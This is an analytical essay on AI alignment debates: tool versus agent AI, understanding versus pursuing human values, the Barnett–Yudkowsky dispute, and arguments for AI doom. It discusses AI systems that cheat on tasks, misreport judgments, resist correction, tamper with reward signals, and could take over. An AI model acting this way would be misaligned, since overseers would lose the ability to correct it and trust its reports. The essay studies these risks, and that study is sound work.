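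Later AI systems fit Goertzel's and Loosemore's descriptions better than the institute's. They learn their habits from human writing and human ratings, a kind of upbringing, rather than from a formula, and researchers have studied many early versions without triggering a takeoff. The results support Goertzel's optimism less clearly, since a little narrow training can make a model behave badly in many other situations.

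### Tool AI

Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would do best by some measure. The tool then presents the result to a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected general AI to work as a tool by default too.

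He distinguished a tool from what the institute called an oracle, an AI that has its own goals but is confined and allowed only to answer questions. A tool would have no goals, and so no reason to deceive anyone.

Karnofsky considered an agent far more dangerous than a tool. If the institute built an agent that it believed to be Friendly, he gave more than a 90 percent chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. His reason was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He quoted a comment by the LessWrong writer Wei Dai, who compared such an argument to proofs in cryptography, which still often turn out to contain errors or to define security wrongly. With a tool, people could test a design before anyone let it act. Karnofsky therefore thought that if the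 institute's work affected the risk at all, it would increase it.

Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had never answered the tool idea in clear writing. Yudkowsky did so in mid-2012. He first denied that the omission was negligent, since neither the founders of AI nor Russell and Norvig, who wrote its leading textbook, had thought of tool AI as the obvious solution. He then asked what it would mean for a very capable program to explain its advice. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a program recommends a DNA sequence that will make a protein to cure cancer, nobody may be able to check the claim.

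A program can also affect people by choosing what to show them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease and the program answers that he will certainly die of it soon. The program only displays text, but it chose this answer because it predicted that he would then kill himself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

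Karnofsky suggested testing the idea on AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design, by having it report the best action instead of taking it. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI combines a vast number of programs that predict what it will sense next, and nobody knows which part of any program represents a tree or a person. Its users therefore couldn't ask it for an outcome in human terms. Karnofsky answered that engineers regularly build understandable interfaces for software that doesn't think as people do. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting how Netflix customers would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its predictions would be much harder to explain.

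The history of language models supports each man on a different point. Early chatbots only answered questions, and no programmer gave them a utility function to maximize, so Karnofsky was right that general abilities could come first in something close to a tool. But he expected the tool's reasoning to be transparent, and nobody can read a model's billions of learned numbers the way a person reads a list of routes. A model can produce an explanation in English, but the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

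A short program can also turn a tool into an agent. It asks a model what to do next, carries out the answer, gives the model the result and asks again. This replaces "explain" with "execute" and requires no new theory of goals. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, quotes Branwen's prediction that people would want agents because they would be more intelligent and worth more money. When West asked how the prediction had fared, one reader replied that AI was more general than Karnofsky's side had expected but still "extremely non-agentic". Another thought AI was plainly heading toward agents, and said he would consider himself very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete five years later. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's computers.

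Muehlhauser had warned that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent. If each of twenty teams has an independent 95 percent chance of building only tools, the chance that all twenty do so is only about 36 percent. Hardly any company tried to build only tools, because customers will pay more for a finished job than for advice on how to do it. Karnofsky had considered such a race and thought it called for security measures against people who launch unsafe agents. He doubted that anyone racing for power would stop to use a theory of Friendliness.

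Karnofsky's objection still has some force. The agent loop lets a model act on a user's task but doesn't give it a lasting goal of its own. So the spread of agents has removed a safeguard he hoped for, but it hasn't shown that the institute was right about what goals agents would have.

### The institute's standing and the experts' opinions

When an argument is hard to check, people look at who is making it. Karnofsky thought that an organization with such large claims, and such confidence in its own rationality, should have some obvious successes. He had read most of the essays and enjoyed them, but he compared them to sensible essays on basketball, which don't prove that their author can play. Two famous supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, hadn't publicly endorsed the institute's specific views. The institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22 percent of that year's budget.

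Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He wrote that the institute's leaders had often been irrational about running it and hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. Two former employees had taken the money, and the institute had since won court judgments against them and tightened its controls. Its representatives had told GiveWell (2011) that they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, which could eventually cost several million dollars a year.

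Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, told Karnofsky that a Google developer, Moshe Looks, had urged AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right" (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Tallinn called Looks Google's lead developer of general AI, though Muehlhauser later noted that Google didn't really have a team for that.

The theft and the endorsements were relevant to Karnofsky's decision because the institute was asking him to rely on its judgment where its reasoning was missing. They don't affect whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, and a clear written argument would have made them matter much less, at least to readers who only wanted to know about the risk.

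Kruel had asked why people who knew more than he did weren't alarmed, and from 2011 to 2013 he wrote to AI researchers to find out. The *Interview Series On Risks From AI* lists more than two dozen who replied, including Loosemore and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reports that Kruel's questions included by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. IIIM, the research institute of one interviewee, said in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* that he and John Laird had helped to dispel some concerns. Legg, however, told Kruel that the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5 percent or 50, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

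The interviews show that expert opinion was divided, but they can't be used to estimate the proportions, because Kruel chose whom to contact and replies were voluntary. One LessWrong reader thought his letter looked so eccentric that it would prejudice researchers against the idea before they had considered it.

The appeal to experts has weakened since. Goertzel had named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil as well-informed people who didn't accept the Scary Idea. Five years later, in *Superintelligence* (2015), Goertzel replied to a celebrated book in which Bostrom called AI a potentially major existential risk and argued for heavy regulation. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had come to take the risks from AI much more seriously, and the foundation he then ran gave a grant to the institute, by now called MIRI. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book-Review* describes AI safety as a hobby of "a few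 weird transhumanists" that grew into a respectable field, with teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. It also reports that Yudkowsky thought these teams' solutions would fail and that the problem was harder than everyone else believed. The field's growth is therefore only partial support for his views, since the field disagrees with him about how hard the problem is.

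## The dispute over what the essays said about knowing and pursuing values

Loosemore also made an objection that people still disputed a decade later. In a common story about AI, a machine told to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thought that a machine so confused about pleasure would be just as confused about everything else, including how to aim a weapon at its enemies, and so would never become powerful. He thought a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its makers had meant.

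Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, answered him in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013). He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, but denied that this would make it do what they meant. Its goals would come from the first version of the program, which its makers had to write before they or the machine understood human values well, and without the finished superintelligence to ask for help. They could instruct the machine to become Friendly as soon as it knew what that meant. But they would have to give the early version some test for "Friendly", and if the test was faulty, the machine would go on applying it however much it later learned.

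Loosemore later accused his opponents of assuming that an AI would treat its own conclusions as infallible. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replies that Yudkowsky did not assume this. In Yudkowsky's view, the machine would listen to the protests of people on the drip and correctly conclude that its programmers had made a mistake. It would carry on anyway, because they had not programmed it to want what they wanted.

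A reader of Bensinger's essay pointed out that somebody would have to get machines to understand language anyway, since a machine that couldn't would hardly count as a general AI. Bensinger's argument is strongest if a machine comes to understand language only after people can no longer change its goals. If it does so earlier, people can use it to help shape the goals of its successors.

### Understanding, ranking and pursuit

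People who say that an AI "knows" human values may mean any of three things:

- *Understanding*: the AI can predict what people want and how they would judge an outcome.
- *Ranking*: people have a function they can consult, which takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is by human standards.
- *Pursuit*: the AI acts to bring about the outcomes that people would rank highly.

Suppose a woman owns some valuable paintings. A con man may understand perfectly what she cares about and use that knowledge to rob her. An honest appraiser will tell her which painting is worth most but has no particular wish to protect it. A good trustee looks after the paintings as she would want. Similarly, an AI that understands what people value could lie or stay silent, so its understanding doesn't guarantee a ranking that people can use.

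Researchers later divided the problem slightly differently. Outer alignment means choosing the right objective to train for, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. The Outcome Pump, the wish-granting machine with the exploding gas main, fails only at outer alignment, since it carries out its settings exactly. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin failed at inner alignment, because researchers rewarded it for getting the coin but it learned to head for the end of the level. A reliable ranking would solve much of outer alignment but leave inner alignment unsolved.

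### Barnett's case against MIRI

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many people thought its common sense refuted *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. MIRI's writers answered that they had never expected understanding to be the problem. In October, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepted this answer but argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to get an AI to rank outcomes by human values and to get it to pursue the better ones, and that GPT-4 had gone a long way toward solving the first problem.

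Much of his evidence came from MIRI's later writing. Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, described a "value identification problem", the problem of specifying to an advanced agent which outcomes are valuable, and named the complexity of value as a central difficulty. Another Arbital page described the need for a function that would take a physical description of the universe and return its true value to people. According to that page, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for a program that could infer this function from evidence.

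Barnett also cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, who used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. When the broom is 99 percent sure the cauldron is full, adding another bucket might raise its confidence to 99.9 percent. That adds 0.009 to its expected score, and the flood subtracts nothing. Soares said the objective had left out other things Mickey cared about, which is a fault in the ranking. In the same talk, he treated learning the right objective and connecting the machine to it as separate parts of the work.

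Barnett argued from ordinary experience with GPT-4, which usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people intended rather than what they had literally asked. His standard was the judgment of an ordinary person. He expected that people would soon be able to show a model an outcome, ask whether it was good, and rely on the answer about as much as on a human's, and he was willing to bet on it. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that anyone had completely solved the ranking problem.

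If Barnett was right, the complexity of value matters less than it used to. It still means that programmers can't write the values out by hand, but it is little evidence about whether a machine that learns them will be hard to align. One commenter's summary, which Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate, was that the message that has to go into the machine is now very short, because a program can call GPT and ask it what is good.

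### Asking GPT and phoning a stranger

Yudkowsky replied that he had always separated prediction from preference. He wrote that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict something as simple as whether a person would give a thumbs-up. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of such a machine if anyone could build one, but they aren't what makes it hard to build. He admitted that he hadn't expected GPT-4 and so hadn't worded his older explanations to prevent misreadings that became tempting only after it appeared.

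Barnett said that most of this answered a claim he had explicitly rejected. His objection seems fair, because a usable ranking is more than a good prediction. But Yudkowsky's comparison can still be used against Barnett's actual claim, since a ranking could also be a useful part that nobody knows how to connect to a machine's goals.

Bensinger asked what problem consulting an AI about human values solved when one could consult a human. In the same discussion, a commenter noted that one could also write a very short program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. Nobody thinks that phoning a stranger, or even a moral philosopher, would solve part of the alignment problem.

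Others thought this was a bad comparison. A person on the phone is slower and less capable than a superintelligence, and can't take in everything relevant to its decision. A language model built into the AI could share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning as it went along. Speed also matters during training. A person who takes a minute to judge an answer would need more than eight working years to make a million judgments, while many copies of a model could make them quickly.

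The telephone comparison correctly illustrates that a machine need not act on a judge's verdict, however good the judge is. But it doesn't account for developers using a fast judge while they are still shaping the machine's goals, which they could hardly do with a stranger on the phone.

### A judge for dilemmas and a target for an optimizer

Soares, by contrast, argued that the hard part of specifying values is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering dilemmas as well as people do doesn't accomplish this. He had at first found it hard to see why Barnett thought GPT-4's answers mattered, and he suggested a test question in which Alice is in labor and needs to get to the hospital, but your car has a flat tire. A model would answer correctly by saying to call an ambulance.

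A judge of plans can give reliable advice and still lead to disaster when a machine searches for the plan it rates highest. Suppose the judge is usually sound but wildly overrates one plan in 10,000. Someone who asks about a single ordinary plan will almost certainly get good advice. A machine that uses the same judge to score a million plans will find about 100 overrated ones, and the plan with the highest score will probably be one of them.

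Barnett answered that GPT-4 understood much subtler points of morality than whether to call an ambulance. He thought that if ordinary people could single out what was worth optimizing for, GPT-4 nearly could too. Soares denied that people could do this directly, at least in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimizer. He thought that careful people could do it indirectly, by describing a process for working out what they would want instead of listing what they want. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said that upcoming models trained only on pre-1990 text wouldn't invent such an indirect approach when asked what superintelligent machines should do.

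That prediction tests whether a model can have an original idea about alignment, so it isn't much of a test of moral judgment, as Soares partly acknowledged. He also conceded that if the indirect approach works, learning values isn't all that hard, and he put choosing something worth optimizing at less than a fifth of the alignment problem. He still thought it would be much worse to point a superintelligence at a model's idea of a human than at an actual careful human, because small errors in how the model reflects on its values could grow into large differences in the values it ends up with.

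Another commenter questioned whether a short description helps at all. A machine with a good model of the world needs little further information to identify human values, but it also needs little to identify other goals. Suppose training favors simpler goals, so that each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability. If $V$ is the intended goal, $W$ is another goal that fits the training equally well, and $M$ is the machine's model of the world, then

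$$\frac{P(V)}{P(W)}=2^{\,K(W\mid M)-K(V\mid M)}$$

If $V$ takes 30 bits to describe and $W$ takes 25, the machine is 32 times as likely to end up with $W$. A better model might reduce these figures to 20 and 15, but the odds would stay the same. Good judgment in a model is therefore encouraging only if it shortens the description of the intended goal more than it shortens the descriptions of its rivals.

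This weakens the inference that the problem is easy because the message is short. It doesn't show that the rivals are simpler, and nobody knows whether training weighs goals by this rule. If developers know what a particular rival is, they can also add examples that rule it out.

### The note of 2024 and Barnett's restatement

In the note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were misrepresenting the essay. He pointed out that its example isn't an AI, and said he would have used one if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. He had meant the essay as one step in a larger argument about what people must get a superintelligence to want.

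Barnett wasn't sure whether the note was aimed at him, but he restated his case in the comments. He argued that if people had a transparent function that reliably returned how good a given state of the world is, they would only have to make an AI care about "the output of this function" instead of something enormously complicated. That goal takes very few words to specify. He thought language models had brought such a function much closer.

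Yudkowsky conceded that a perfect function of this kind might simplify some approaches to alignment, but wrote that they would still be too hard because "nobody has a way of getting an AI to point at ...". The function also can't be connected to an AI in the abstract, since something physical has to compute it and deliver the result. If a person does this by pressing a button, an AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will learn that it can get the button pressed by drugging the person or building a robot to press it.

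Barnett thought supervisors could probably stay in control, because checking work is usually easier than producing it, and tools without goals of their own could help them check. He also said that Yudkowsky's reply was about inner alignment, while his own point was about outer alignment. Yudkowsky rejected that division. Other people had invented it years after he wrote the essay, and he didn't think it separated the problem cleanly.

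The terms are later than the essay, but later terms can describe an older argument. Yudkowsky's point about the button is more substantial. The AI in his example pursues the signal instead of what the signal is supposed to measure, and a better ranking wouldn't correct that if the AI can tamper with the signal. This is a good reason to doubt that Barnett's function would make AI safe, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that language models have made such a function easier to build.

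### What the texts support

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* supports both readings. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand or disobey its owner. His mother dies because he can't describe what he wants, which is a failure in how outcomes are ranked. The essay also measures complexity by the length of a message that would describe "all the judgments you would make", so its standard is one person's judgments rather than a perfected morality. Describing those judgments is close to the problem Barnett says GPT-4 has made easier.

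However, Yudkowsky never says in the essay that a machine couldn't learn those judgments. He says a safe genie "must share the same values that led you to make the wish", and a genie that could merely recite them wouldn't qualify. His note is therefore correct about what the essay didn't claim, but it is less convincing as an answer to Barnett, who never attributed that claim to him.

"Magical Categories" gives Barnett his best evidence. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that novices think the difficulty is forcing an AI to obey, but "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data could fully settle early in the AI's development. Someone who can't communicate a category has no reliable ranking to give the machine, let alone one that it pursues. This is hard to read as a warning only about machines that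 know what is good and don't care.

Yet in a comment exchange with Legg, Yudkowsky described an unfriendly AI that predicts human moral reasoning very accurately and uses its predictions to manipulate people. The AI never works out what people would want if they knew all the facts, because they don't, and the answer has no effect on how they behave. So he had already distinguished understanding human values from pursuing them. In the same comment, he was more optimistic about ranking than "Magical Categories" sounds. He suggested that an AI could learn most of what it needed by observing people, and that programmers might then need to do little more to turn its predictive model of human moral reasoning into an idealized one.

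MIRI's later texts are just as mixed. Barnett quoted a paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Bensinger answered that Soares meant finding the preferences inside an AI's model of a person and connecting them to the AI's own goals, a task that combines ranking with pursuit. The connection would also have to hold when the AI changes how it describes the world. For example, programmers might teach an AI to value diamond by identifying carbon atoms in its model of physics. If the AI later switches to a model that uses protons, neutrons and electrons instead, it may find nothing there that matches its goal.

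Barnett also pointed to a 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a claim that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". One participant in the later dispute objected that the exchange was about when superintelligence would arrive, not how to align it. That is right, but the timing still affects the alignment argument, because if machines understand English only shortly before they become superintelligent, people have little time to use that understanding to set the machines' goals. Bensinger has since admitted that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science.

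Barnett can fairly claim that Yudkowsky and his colleagues presented the specification of values as a serious difficulty, and that language models are evidence it is easier than they made it sound. Yudkowsky can fairly claim, without contradicting Barnett, that he expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that neither understanding nor a ranking would make it pursue what they value. Much of the quarrel arose because each side answered a cruder version of the other's position, and MIRI's writers made it worse by using "value specification" loosely. Bensinger called the term confusingly vague and said that his 2013 essay was also confusing in places.

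The arguments were scattered across many texts, which made the dispute worse. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that their critics offered no standard argument they could respond to and had no single text that united them. Barnett thought MIRI's current arguments mattered much more than what it had believed ten years earlier.

### Judgment and conduct in trained models

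To measure how far a model acts on its moral judgments, a researcher has to test both its judgments and its actions. She could describe 100 shortcuts, all of them cheating, and ask the model which ones are cheating, then give it tasks in which it could take each one. If the model correctly identifies 95 but takes 30, at least 25 of those it took were ones it had identified as cheating, since it misjudged only five. Its score of 95 percent on the questions alone would not reveal this.

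The training experiments of 2025 mainly measured behavior, but they also allow some inferences about knowledge. Betley and colleagues' examples of insecure code contained no arguments about ethics, so they can hardly have taught GPT-4o that enslaving people is acceptable. Wang and colleagues restored such a model's behavior with a few hundred good examples. That is far too few to teach morality from scratch, so the model had probably kept the relevant knowledge.

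The study by MacDiarmid and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. Telling their model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced its misbehavior elsewhere, even though this gave it no information about whether sabotage is wrong.

These results support Yudkowsky's distinction between what a system knows and what it pursues. They don't support his claim that nobody can direct an AI toward a chosen goal, at least for present systems, because a modest amount of training both worsened and improved their conduct. But researchers could see the bad conduct they corrected, so the results don't show that the same methods would work on a system able to hide its aims.

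METR found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that a company had released rather than one that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. But the model may have misread its instructions in some cases, so the finding doesn't directly measure the gap between a model's judgment and its conduct.

One commenter asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicted good behavior and didn't prefer it. Its training began with predicting text, but that doesn't show how the finished network chooses what to do. Both the claim that a model merely understands values and the claim that it cares about them require evidence about its conduct. Polite answers in ordinary conversations are some evidence of good aims, but they are weaker evidence about situations in which the model could gain something by behaving badly.

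Barnett's proposal also faces a difficulty because a model that judges correctly may not act on its judgment. An ordinary function has no goals, but when a language model is used to rank outcomes, its answer is an action that its goals can affect. If it has learned to seek approval or protect another AI, it could identify the better outcome and still report the wrong one. People could check its rankings against their own in cases they understand, but they would most want its help in cases they don't. There, they could trust the ranking only as far as they trusted the model to be honest, which is part of pursuing values and not just knowing them.

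## Where the premises appear in the case for doom since 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence), a list of 43 reasons for thinking that AI will kill everyone. He had tried and failed several times to write an organized version, so he apologized and settled for "a poorly organized list of individual rants" (Yudkowsky 2022). He didn't argue for some of the oldest premises. He wrote that readers should already know that a capable mind can have almost any goal and that most goals give it reasons to gather power.

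He set a low bar for success. He would be satisfied with an AI that could carry out one enormous task with less than an even chance of killing over a billion people, and he would count alignment as solved if anyone survived. He thought people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he argued that they have no such textbook, little time and only one attempt.

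### The argument in steps

Chalmers's 2010 paper argued for superintelligence but not for doom. He later asked whether anyone had set out the argument for doom with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger (2023) set it out this way in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He warned that people actually come to expect doom by weighing many kinds of evidence, and that he hadn't waited for his MIRI colleagues to endorse his version.

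He writes about "STEM-level" AI, which has the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. By "early" he means within five years of the moment when a developer correctly sees that it could build such a system within a year. Slightly simplified, his argument runs as follows:

1. A STEM-level AI that understands its situation, and doesn't value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill everyone if it can.
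2. STEM-level AIs won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will make early STEM-level AIs capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If steps 1 to 3 hold, and nobody makes a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination first, early STEM-level AI will very likely kill everyone.
5. Very likely, nobody will make such a breakthrough first.

Bensinger calls the first three steps strong defaults. If each had a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, all three would hold only 73 percent of the time. For all three to hold 95 percent of the time, each would need a chance above 98 percent. Bensinger saw this problem and offered to stipulate that "strong" means strong enough to make step 4 true. Step 4 then follows from the first three, but a reader has to be extremely sure of those three.

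Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) for a general audience. They say in *Resources for Introduction* that the book covers the whole core argument by itself and that its long online supplement is for readers with particular questions. The first of its three parts makes the basic case, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, presents its conclusion as one easy prediction, that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

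Hanson read the book the day it came out and summarized its argument in a few sentences in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. The argument, as he summarized it, is that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. Nobody could easily have predicted that people would like sucralose, or that peacocks would like giant colorful tails. So nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill everyone, and most of the things they might want would give them a reason to do so.

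Neither Bensinger's steps nor Hanson's summary contains a badly worded wish, or a future that loses its worth because one value is missing.

### What became of the seven premises

The claim about steering has hardly changed. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, whether or not it has feelings. This is close to the 2008 definition of optimization without the arithmetic. Bensinger requires even less, since a system's goal needn't be its only one or stay perfectly stable, and may even come from several systems interacting. This looser requirement makes the claim easier to defend, but a system whose goals keep shifting is less likely to carry through a long plan against its makers.

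The claim that human values aren't universal also reappears, with new illustrations. Birds who find it obvious that a nest should hold a prime number of stones replace the pebble sorters. In *Orthogonality*, one bird explains that "thirteen is correct" is the true answer to a question that birds are born asking, so an alien with other aims isn't disagreeing with them about it. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that kindness may have originated in early humans' need to predict one another, which each could do by using their own brain as a model of the others' brains. That may be why people wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe. On this account, an AI that learned to predict people in some other way would have no particular reason to wince at their pain.

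Yudkowsky now uses the complexity of human values for a narrower purpose. His 2016 introduction to LessWrong's *complexity of value* limited the idea to an AI that has to do the right thing "without further looking at humans". In *AGI Ruin* he went further and said that people couldn't even *teach* their values to an AI on the first try. But he used this argument against only one of two approaches, building an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection.

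The other approach is to build a "corrigible" AI, one that accepts correction although its values differ from those of its makers. He thinks this will fail because correction gets in the way of almost any goal, so a mind that is good at pursuing goals will tend to resist it. This argument does not depend on complexity. He compares training such a mind not to resist to teaching a machine ordinary arithmetic except that 222 + 222 = 555.

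Bensinger divides the problem in much the same way. He considers it almost impossible to give one of the first STEM-level AIs all of people's core values, so developers would aim for just enough of them to prevent a catastrophe, and he expects them to miss that too. The complexity of human values therefore shows that the first target is small, but the later argument moves on from that target almost immediately. It depends on people also missing a far larger target, which includes every AI that would leave some people alive.

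In *AGI Ruin*, the wish-granting genie appears only as a joke about people who think they can write down a goal, add computing power and get what they asked for. Yudkowsky's main complaint is now that the machine won't adopt the goal. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, he and Soares first object to Elon Musk's plan for a truth-seeking AI on the grounds that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. They then add that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people aren't an efficient way to produce truths. When people proposed AIs in 2007 that would maximize creativity or happiness, Yudkowsky relied almost entirely on the second kind of objection.

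Their example is Musk's chatbot Grok, which called itself MechaHitler in 2025 after his company, xAI, told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. The episode illustrates how loosely an instruction controls a model. It is weaker evidence about training, because xAI put the instruction in the text that precedes each conversation rather than training it into the model.

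| Premise | Early essay | Later passage | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Steering power can serve almost any goal | "Measuring Optimization Power" | *AGI Ruin*, preamble; Bensinger, step 1 | Kept |
| 2a. Human values aren't universal | "No Universally Compelling Arguments" | Bensinger, step 2, which cites the essay | Kept |
| 2b. Human values aren't simple | *Thou Art Godshatter* | *AGI Ruin*, item 24 | Recast: too complicated to teach on the first try |
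| 3. Incomplete instructions are unsafe | "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" | Bensinger, step 2; the reply to Musk | Recast as a second line of argument |
| 4. Near misses lose most of the value | "Value is Fragile" | Bensinger, remarks on what would replace humanity | Hardly used to argue for extinction |
| 5. Labeled examples don't transmit values | "Magical Categories" | *AGI Ruin*, items 16–20 | Recast: training doesn't instill the goal trained for |
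| 6. Capability can rise very fast | "Hard Takeoff" | *AGI Ruin*, items 1 and 15; Bensinger, step 3 | Recast: a large jump, whatever causes it |
| 7a. The first attempt must succeed | "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" | *AGI Ruin*, item 3 | Kept, and now central |
| 7b. People reason too badly | The 2006 chapter on biases | *AGI Ruin*, items 37–43 | Recast: the failings of a field and its companies |

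### A goal that training doesn't instill

A company trains a network by measuring how badly it does on its examples, a number called the loss, and adjusting the network to lower it. In the simplest method, gradient descent, each adjustment is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule changes $\theta$ in the opposite direction. The procedure that changes $\theta$ uses $L$, but the finished network consists only of $\theta$. Any values of $\theta$ that give good answers have a low loss, whatever the network is "trying" to do when it gives them.

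Yudkowsky concludes in *AGI Ruin* that training a system on an exact loss doesn't make it pursue that loss in new conditions. This is the main premise he has added since the early essays, and he and Soares titled the book's fourth chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" (*Resources for Chapter 4*).

His evidence is human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness alone and produced people who use contraception. He had used this history in *Thou Art Godshatter* to explain why humans have so many different values, and in 2022 he used it to predict what training does to an AI. The 2025 supplement gives a similar example about food, in which ancestral humans might have seemed to care about eating healthy meals, but their descendants built a civilization that could make Oreos.

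The timing also worries him. On his account, farming came about 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise, and even then people's desires still led them to reproduce. Contraception and many other inventions came afterward, much too quickly for natural selection to respond. An AI might similarly behave well for most of its development and then, after a sharp gain in ability, break many of its makers' assumptions at once.

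He also gives a reason to expect skills to last better than good aims. If an engineer is wrong about how much weight a bridge can bear, the bridge may fall, and she learns something that applies to other bridges. But if a system's goal differs from the intended one yet agrees with it in every training case, no failure in training exposes the difference. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin had such a goal.

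### Objections to the evolution analogy

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, attacked the analogy in March 2023 in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a response to a podcast interview. He argued that natural selection never trained anyone's values directly. It selected genes that build a brain with some innate rewards, and the brain learns from experience what to like. A woman today likes ice cream because she has eaten it and her brain rewarded her, while her distant ancestors learned other tastes from other food. Their minds had different training, he concluded, so the example doesn't show a trained mind behaving unexpectedly in a new environment. His lesson for developers was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

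This works better for ice cream than for contraception. A woman can decide to take the pill without ever having been rewarded for it, because she knows what it does and wants sex without pregnancy. A capable AI could likewise reason from its existing goals to an action its trainers had not thought to penalize. Trainers also cannot avoid rewarding bad actions they fail to recognize. Yudkowsky had pointed out in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make systematic errors, and that a system that learns from the raters will learn those errors too. A reader of Pope's essay added that Pope seemed to assume everyone building AI would be trying to align it.

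In a second essay, Pope explained the sudden human advance differently. For most of prehistory, most of what a person learned died with her. Once people could pass on much more of it, knowledge accumulated over generations and human abilities grew far faster than genes could change. An AI training run has no similar obstacle to remove, because the network keeps what it learns from one step to the next. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that AI might make a sudden jump by some other route. That is possible, but anyone predicting the jump from human history then needs evidence for the other route.

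Yudkowsky had anticipated such objections in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that readers would think of reasons why gradient descent differs from natural selection, for example that it passes on more information at each step. He advised them to be suspicious of these reasons, because evolution is the only known case in which an outer process of this kind produced a general intelligence.

A single case can't make anyone nearly certain, though. For someone who starts with no opinion about how often something happens, Laplace's rule gives the probability that it will happen next time, after it has happened in $s$ of $n$ cases, as

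$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

After one case out of one, that is 2/3. Yudkowsky's confidence has to come mostly from his theoretical reasons, such as his argument about bridges and goals.

The answer also depends on which cases to count. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, responded to *AGI Ruin* later in June 2022. He agreed with Yudkowsky on much, including that AI could permanently disempower humanity. But he thought animal breeding was a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers deliberately choose what to train for. He expected that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would keep those traits across the whole present range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly people carefully ran the breeding program and never stopped, he thought it might fail only at a level of ability far above today's.

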